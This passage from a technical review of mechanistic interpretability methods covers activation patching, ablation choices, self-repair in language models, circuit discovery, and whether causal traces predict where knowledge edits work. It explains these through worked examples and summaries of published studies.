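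During the largest Pythia model's training, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned some of the task.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs. When the team trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Unfamiliar names are therefore a useful test. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which maps to allow. Testing generalisation isn't a complete safeguard, because the maps did work on new prompts with familiar names.

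Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. The same problem arose with probes, because a sufficiently powerful classifier can learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the state.

### Separating the inputs an explanation fits

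An accuracy of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell which:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the state that best matches the proposed variable, by patching or distributed alignment search.
3. Test pairs of inputs and link two inputs if swapping the state gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
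4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and see which properties of the input it relies on.

The first test used a GPT-2 small model trained to work out whether "(p and q) or r" is true, where p, q and r are each true half the time. One state in layer 7 seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups by whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the final answer equals r, which suggests that the state carries only r.

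If the state carries only r, a swap gives the wrong output when r is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "p and q". The first happens half the time and the second 37.5% of the time, so 18.75% of swaps should fail. The expected accuracy is therefore about 81%, close to the measured figure, which means a wrong explanation can score high enough to look mostly correct.

Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for "p and q" and separated that expression into its parts. The results fit a model that computes "(p and q) or r" as written, rather than the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

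The second test used Gemma-2-2B and prompts that list ten groups of things, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled a cup?" It tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by recording the position of the right group in the list. Overall, only 24% of pairs were linked. The explanation worked when the answer was in one of the first three groups or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. On new prompts, a rule based on position alone picked out inputs with 90% accuracy, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

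The third test looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones.

However, high accuracy within a group does not always show that the patch had an effect. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is still "English", so a patch that did nothing would pass. The logic task has the same problem when "p and q" is true, because the final answer is then always "true". The position test is more convincing because its successful group includes four different positions, and a swap between them should change the answer. It is therefore useful to count how many of the linked pairs required the output to change.

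The method also needs a proposed explanation to start from, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on explanations with one variable. If several variables interact, an error in any of them can break a link, so there may be no large group to find.

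## When components back each other up

A test that changes one state at a time can miss a component if another one does the same job, just as removing one mention of a repeated fact can leave the answer unchanged. It can also miss two components that work only together. The direction of the patch determines which of these errors occurs.

### Restoring and breaking in toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda compare two invented circuits in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the answer. In the first circuit, C is active if either A or B is active. In the second, C is active only if both are. Suppose an active C adds 4 to the logit difference, and A and B are both active in the clean run and both inactive in the corrupted run. The last column is for a third circuit, in which A and B contribute 2 each.

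| Logit difference after the patch | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Restore B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Restore A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Break A only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Break B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Break A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either A or B is enough on its own, restoring one recovers everything and breaking one changes nothing, so a researcher who only broke components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both are needed, restoring one recovers nothing and breaking one destroys the answer. Restoring and breaking components give matching results only in the last column, where the components don't interact.

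These cases show why restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the output, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary. A score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Restoring also tends to find the last step of a chain. In all three circuits, restoring C's output recovers the full 4, because that output reflects the clean A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Restoring one component at a time finds only the neuron, while breaking finds the head as well.

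Restoring a single state often has little effect, while breaking one often has a large one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ very little, which makes restoring more sensitive and breaking less so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (removing a component or overwriting its output), partly because a model may contain several redundant circuits.

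A high attribution score doesn't establish either property. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons in Gemma-2-2B that would keep its output the same when the prompt changed. They went down a list ranked by attribution, kept each neuron that helped, and later dropped any they didn't need. On film-review sentiment, an average of 1.5 neurons preserved the output 91.9% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the three neurons with the highest attribution. But they held each chosen neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, so the result shows only that these neurons can force the output. Their normal activity may not be enough to produce it.

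### Self-repair after a component is removed

The first well-known case of redundancy in a language model came from the name task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup name movers make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would predict.

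Researchers measure this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the component is removed and the later layers recompute. One might expect the removal to disrupt later layers too, which would make the total effect larger than the direct effect.

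In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at the final token with outputs from other prompts. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Part of the repair came from later attention layers. In one example, after the team removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The rest came from late MLPs. These normally lower the score of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. The MLPs' share of the repair grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

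Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

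self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

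### How the repair happens

Some of the repair involves no other component at all. The normalisation step before the output divides the final vector by a measure of its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the vector, and the division then scales up everything that remains. If r is the old length divided by the new one, then

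change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose an answer has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head gives r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in length has offset more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

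McGrath and colleagues saw a second mechanism in the late MLPs, where neurons partly cancel what a head contributes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

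That head's importance is 1.0 if measured by what it contributes in the intact model, and 0.3 if measured by what the model would lose without it. Partial repair is a manageable problem when finding a circuit, because a head that matters a lot will usually still stand out at 30% of its full effect. Heads near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

Neither mechanism fully accounts for the backup name movers, which start copying the name themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers can do the same job, each correcting whatever error remains in the current guess. If an early head corrects the error, later ones have nothing left to correct. In support of this, the backup heads also copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But the induction heads that continue repeated patterns don't seem to have such replacements, though Rushing and Nanda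 describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Dormant backups or constant opposition

Finding a backup is difficult because, in the intact model, it can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the known components first. They score each remaining head by

growth = effect of removing it once the known set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

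In the toy circuit where either component is enough, removing B has no effect while A is present but an effect of 4 once A is removed, so B's growth is 4. For GPT-2 small, the method needs 284 runs per prompt, two for each of the 141 remaining heads plus two shared runs.

The method separated the eight known backups well from the other heads, scoring 0.941, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. As a control, the team removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, and the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the heads the method selected at their original outputs also prevented much of the repair.

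The team also tested eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. In all eight, adding the heads with the most growth completed a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads. Random heads are a fairly weak baseline, though, and the method also depends on the researcher already knowing the main components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied whether Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge a statement to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, the team varied its strength. For a neuron set to the value v, the strength, or dose, is

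λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal value on the statement, and m is halfway between that and its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the two statements, and −1 replaces its value with the one from the other statement.

The team then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict at each dose. If a backup switched on, its contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead changed roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

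Of these 68 components, 52 opposed the signal. In the intact model, where the signal was strong, they worked against the verdict or supported it less, and they moved towards supporting it as the signal weakened. The other 16 moved with the signal. This ratio may not be typical, since the team selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

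The measurements in the two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Suppose a head's contribution is 0.5 − 0.5λ. It is 0 at full signal (λ = 1) and 0.5 when the signal is gone (λ = 0), so a researcher who measured only those two points would seem to see a dormant backup switch on, even though the head followed the same rule throughout. Measurements at intermediate signal strengths are needed to distinguish the two accounts, and so far they favour the straight line. But most of that evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

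They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure might suggest. But the two percentages measure different things, and swapping in a value from a similar statement may not necessarily shorten the final vector the way removing a head usually does.

### What to put in a removed component's place

The dose formula also shows why setting a component to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so m is 2. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 2) / (3 − 2) = −2, which harms the answer by signaling "false" more strongly than the false statement does. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 2) / (1 − 2) = 2, which doubles the correct signal and may help the answer.

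Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it can also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the same constant for every prompt, using gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

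They compared the alternatives on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the name task. The middle column gives a typical component's measured importance as a multiple of its importance under the optimised constant, calculated from the ratios in the paper. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Importance relative to the optimised constant | Agreement with matched prompts |
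|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt in the task | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Value from a matched prompt with other names | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The optimised constant gives, by definition, the lowest score possible for a replacement that ignores the prompt, so its low scores are expected. The size of the gap is informative, because a constant also removes all the component's information about the prompt. If zeroing does nine times as much damage, most of that damage must come from something other than the loss of information. Zero ablation also ranks components differently, so no single correction factor would make it agree with the other methods.

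Li and Janson also repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. They trained the constant on 60% of the facts and tested on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise.

Recovery was more concentrated in particular layers with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best five-layer window with noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. With the constant, restoring any one of layers 30, 32 and 34 recovered more than 8%, so researchers may not always need the wide windows that the noise method relied on.

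Part of the higher peak may come from the training, because the constant was trained to make restoring a component work as well as possible. This could favour components that respond well to a specially chosen input. But the training can't easily explain why the middle layers scored lower than with noise, so those lower scores are better evidence for a sharper location than the higher peak is.

Replacing a component's output with an optimised constant doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. This method measures how well the model could do without the component, so a component with a perfect backup would still score zero.

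The value that replaces a component's output also affects how much repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda tested one Pythia-160M head on the tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head's output shortened the final vector on all of these tokens, while replacing it with its mean did so on 99% and replacing it with a value from another text did so on 91%. They suggest either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zeroing only when there is no matched pair to patch from.

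A gentler option for attention heads is to make them attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones, as Garg and Beck did with some heads in their work on recovery from damaged prompts. Each head still passes on an average of the text but can no longer select from it.

### Searching for several components at once

Testing components in pairs would reveal many of these interactions, but GPT-2 small already has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups are far more numerous. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for a whole group directly:

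1. Give each component a number m between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It sets how far to replace the component's state with the one from a counterfactual prompt.
2. Run the model with these mixed states and calculate the effect E on the chosen score.
3. Use gradient descent to reduce 1/(1 + E) + λ₁ × (sum of m) + λ₂ × (sum of m(1 − m)). The first penalty favours small groups, and the second pushes each number towards 0 or 1. (These λs are just weights, unrelated to the dose.)
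4. Increase both penalties gradually, and stop when few enough components have numbers above 0.5.

They compared this with two simpler searches. Individual ranking tests each component alone and keeps those with the highest scores. Greedy search adds the component that helps most alongside those already chosen, then retests all the remaining ones before adding the next. For GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, ranking takes 384 patched runs per prompt, while greedily choosing 40% of the heads takes about 47,000.

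These results come from sentences that test whether the model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations. The score, similar to the one Vig and colleagues used, is the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations.

| Method | Effect, 10% of heads | Effect, 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random groups | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Individual ranking | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
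| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The gradient search came close to the greedy result in a tiny fraction of the time. Its gain over individual ranking was modest, at 6% for the smaller group and 14% for the larger, and this dataset has only 44 sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, individual ranking scored higher on the same sentences when choosing 10% of the heads (0.450 against 0.366). With more heads, individual ranking's score fell to 0.366 while the gradient search's rose to 2.449, which suggests strong interactions between heads in that model.

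The results for single MLP outputs need more caution. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", with "man" as the replacement for "nurse", the gradient search found a group of at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's MLP outputs with an effect of 68 million, compared with 103 for individual ranking. In the example from Vig and colleagues, changing the word in the prompt had an effect of only 92.6. Changing a group of outputs that moves the score so much further than changing the prompt has probably created a combination of states that neither prompt produces. Yan and colleagues have shown that their search is good at maximising a score, but not that it finds the components the model relies on.

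### Punctuation as a test of both properties

A researcher can also choose a group in advance, rather than search for one, and test whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this with full stops and question marks in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the vectors at the punctuation marks to zero to test necessity, or set all the other vectors to zero to test sufficiency.

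In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. From layer 7 upwards, the model still answered accurately when only the punctuation vectors remained. In DeepSeek, it met both conditions in one of 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of them, so the other tokens there must also have carried enough information for the model to answer.

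The GPT-2 result may partly follow from how the task is set up. The prompts appear to end with the question mark, and if the model answers from that position, the question mark's vector has to contain the answer by the last layers. Keeping only the full stops' vectors at layer 7 also gave high accuracy, which is more interesting because it suggests that these vectors held a summary of the text that the model could still use at the question mark.

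A state that is sufficient on its own may fail when other states are present. At layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark's vector, but badly when they zeroed only the full stops and kept the question mark and every other word. They think the extra tokens dilute the question mark's information. When they tested this by keeping different proportions of the other tokens, accuracy fell as the proportion rose.

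The difference between the models is less certain than the result for GPT-2. The researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the other two models, so the difference in training could explain some of the contrast. Zeroing nearly every vector in a layer is also an extreme intervention, and it may affect the three models differently.

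## Checking a result and deciding what it supports

A patch can move the score for reasons unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis. Any large disturbance might change the answer, for example, and the best of several hundred sites may owe its rank to luck. Each check below catches a different error. (The donor is the run that supplies the new state.)

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Replace a state with itself | A fault in the code, such as saving a state at one position and writing it to another |
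| Make a random change of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have had the same effect |
| Shuffle the donors, so that states come from unrelated prompts | The effect comes from something all the donor states share |
| Patch in both directions | The patch pushes the score the same way whatever it copies |
| Choose the site on one set of prompts and test it on another | The site came top by luck |
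| Calculate intervals from the number of distinct prompts | Repeated runs of one prompt make the result look too certain |

The random change is the easiest of these controls to beat because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions overlaps little with the directions that later layers respond to. Shuffled donors are a harder test, since they supply states the model actually produces.

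Separate data matters because a trace covers so many sites that some can show large effects by chance. Suppose none of the 528 cells in a GPT-2 XL grid has a real effect, and each cell's average varies independently with a standard error of 0.01. The highest cell will typically reach about 0.03, three standard errors above zero, but its expected effect on new prompts is 0.

Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a researcher runs 50 prompts with 20 draws of noise each, and half the variance comes from differences between prompts. The 1,000 results then give only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95, independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent is too narrow by a factor of about 3.2. Resampling whole prompts, as in the wider rhyme-planning intervals, accounts for this dependence.

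### Two studies with checks built in

You and colleagues used most of these checks in their November 2026 study of models that can pay to consult an expert. They wanted to know which internal states carry the effect of a change in the prompt, such as adding a cost or describing it as a wait. They worked with three models:

1. On 128 calibration questions, they patched eight layers at three positions: the number stating the cost, the end of the terms, and the last token of the prompt.
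2. They fixed one layer at the cost number and one at the last token, and noted which way each patch moved the margin between asking for help and answering.
3. On 512 questions from a different dataset, they patched these sites in both directions, first with the original wording and costs and then with new ones.
4. They subtracted the effect of a random change of equal size. They also replaced states with themselves as a further control.

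A comparison passed only if copying in each direction moved the margin as the calibration questions had predicted. Suppose copying a state from the paid condition into the free one raises the margin by 3, and the reverse copy raises it by 1. The comparison fails because the reverse copy should have lowered the margin. Half the difference between the two changes is 1, which would look like a modest effect on its own.

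The significance test treated each question as one unit. If a patch has no effect, a question's result is about as likely to be negative as positive. The team therefore flipped the signs of the results for a random set of questions, repeated this 2,000 times, and counted how often the resulting average was at least as extreme as the real one.

Testing 36 comparisons in two directions made 72 tests, of which three or four would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, the next below 0.05/71, and so on. With 2,000 flips, the smallest p-value the test can normally give is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, so a strong result could narrowly pass. With 1,000 flips, the minimum would have been about 0.001, which is too large for any result to pass.

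Half the comparisons passed. The effect of adding a cost appeared at both positions in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The effect of describing the cost as a wait appeared at the last token in all three models, but not at the cost number.

Patching some sites can't have an effect because of the model's design. Gemma-4-E4B-it has 42 layers, and the top 18 reuse attention keys and values from lower layers. From layer 23 upwards, later computation therefore doesn't use the states at positions before the last one, so patching them will score zero on any task.

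Li and colleagues added a different safeguard in their August 2026 study of unstated requirements, such as needing the car at the car wash. Their patch had to work on prompts where the requirement applied and leave matched prompts without the requirement almost unchanged. It appeared to do both in Qwen3-14B. If the patched state had carried only a finished answer, such as "drive", it should have pushed the model strongly towards that answer on both kinds of prompt.

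The absence of an effect in the matched prompts is less certain than the effect itself. The team had set limits of −1 and 1, and the whole 95% interval should fall between them to show that a patch has no important effect. The average change was −0.84. If changes vary between scenarios by about 3, as the paper says is typical, the average over 100 scenarios has a standard error of 0.3. The interval then runs from about −1.4 to −0.25, which is partly outside the limits.

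In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch changed almost nothing, although a probe at the same layer correctly distinguished the two kinds of prompt 88% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the requirement but doesn't use it, though they acknowledge that patching several layers might work. The probe may also have picked up other differences in wording. A result of zero needs a positive control to show that the patch can work. Copying the last token's state at the top layer is a good first control because it must reproduce the donor's output exactly.

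### Does a trace predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose where to edit facts. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's second matrix so that the model gives a new answer. ROME works well in the layers identified by averaging the traces, but this success does not by itself confirm that those layers store the facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and calculated two scores for each fact at each layer. The tracing score was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored clean MLP outputs in a window of five layers, taking the best token. The editing score was

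rewrite score = [P(new answer, edited model) − P(new answer, original model)] / [1 − P(new answer, original model)]

If an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, editing should work best at layers with high tracing scores. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their highest tracing scores outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit, yet editing those facts within layers 4 to 9 still worked.

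The team then measured how much of the variance in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing score alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing score to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

This is partly because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar where success varied more. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing score never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, and states set to zero instead of noised.

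With the five tasks, the researchers tried to restore the link by making editing more like tracing. One prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". In the standard task, the edit made the model answer "Sweden". In one variant, the edit made the model give the answer it had given when noise was added to the subject. A second variant made "Spain" less likely, and a third made it more likely. In the fourth, Fact Forcing, the researchers added noise to the university's name, as in a trace, and edited the weights so that the model answered "Spain" anyway.

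The relationship was clearest in Fact Forcing, where the tracing score explained a further 3% of the variance when the team edited by fine-tuning, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The noisy input seems to be the reason, because the other variants changed the target and direction of the edit without producing the same result. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the trace.

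Hase and colleagues still think a trace finds where a model carries a fact during a run, but they treat where best to edit the weights to change the answer as a separate question. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. They find this surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. If the two questions are separate, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the model carries the fact there. They tested only short factual prompts in English, and no model above 6 billion parameters.

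### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. They repeated an earlier experiment that used probes to identify 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads as carrying information about truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

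This comparison is flawed as a control because the same data determined both the choice of heads and the vectors added to them. At a head where the probe did badly, the vector may have been mostly noise, so the edit would fail even if a better edit to that head could work. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did editing many of the random sets.

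They also trained edits at 24 single heads, picked at random. Edits at five of these heads worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had scored highly on the probes. If the sample is typical, edits at around 200 heads would work this well, so success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there. The heads chosen using the probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be special in a narrower way. As in the dispute over dormant directions, training can find a route that the model doesn't normally use. An edit at a located site should therefore be compared with equally well-trained edits at random sites.

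### What remains of the account of factual recall

The case for Meng and colleagues' account rests on tracing as well as editing. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. ROME also works better on average when it targets that token rather than others, so traces may help choose the token to edit even if they don't help choose the layer.

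*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later found the same pattern in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Disabling MLPs and scoring states by their gradients both identified the same early site. This agreement is better evidence than another run of the same trace because the methods have different weaknesses. The pattern is less uniform among next-token models. Choe and colleagues found that early attention also had large effects in the Qwen family.

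Assigning a fact to a single layer is harder to defend, because the layer can change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, rewording moved the layer from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, and when a peak is broad, its highest point can move several layers without much change in the curve. Reporting the whole curve for several wordings would avoid the problem.

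### Averages that mix different mechanisms

If wording changes how a model reaches an answer, an average over many prompts may describe none of them. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, while component B does the reverse. Each averages 1, the same as if both added 1 on every prompt.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created this situation deliberately. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition problems, prompts about objects in boxes (one puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then asks for the contents of box D), or an equal mixture. Each circuit kept the top 5% of the model's connections. The table gives its faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model:

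| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, although each separate circuit fails on the other's task. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores that it combines two mechanisms.

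A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. The team allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for changes in the circuit when the search is repeated, so some of the failures may reflect an unstable search.

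The name task also splits up in this way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found that circuits for individual prompts form distinct clusters. Heads in different clusters receive different signals, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their patterns of component scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether each circuit fails on the other groups' prompts. Even without grouping, plotting a component's effect on each prompt would show whether it matters greatly on some prompts and not at all on others.

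### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

Repeating a search on slightly different data can also produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three standard tasks 100 times and repeated the search each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

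The instability begins with the individual scores. In GPT-2 small, a connection's score under exact patching typically had a spread across prompts of about half its mean. Under attribution patching, the spread was often larger than the mean. With a spread of half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search keeps only the connections that score above some cut-off, and about one search in six would still drop a connection whose true score is 5% above it.

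The settings of the analysis can matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, two sets of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared 3 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they performed almost equally well, disagreeing with the full model's top answer on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Other circuits in this study matched the full model less well. On the name task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits this inaccurate is only weak evidence that better circuits would also be unstable.

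When different circuits perform equally well, more data may decide between them, but sometimes no amount of data can. This problem is called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrated it in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and several algorithms could pass the interchange tests on it. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

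Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that better scoring can remove some of the instability. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a state, while their method weights the gradient at each step by how much the state changed at that step. If the gradient is 1 during a step where the state doesn't change, then 3 during a step where it rises by 2, integrated gradients gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the new method gives 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with the new scores as with integrated gradients, and often more.

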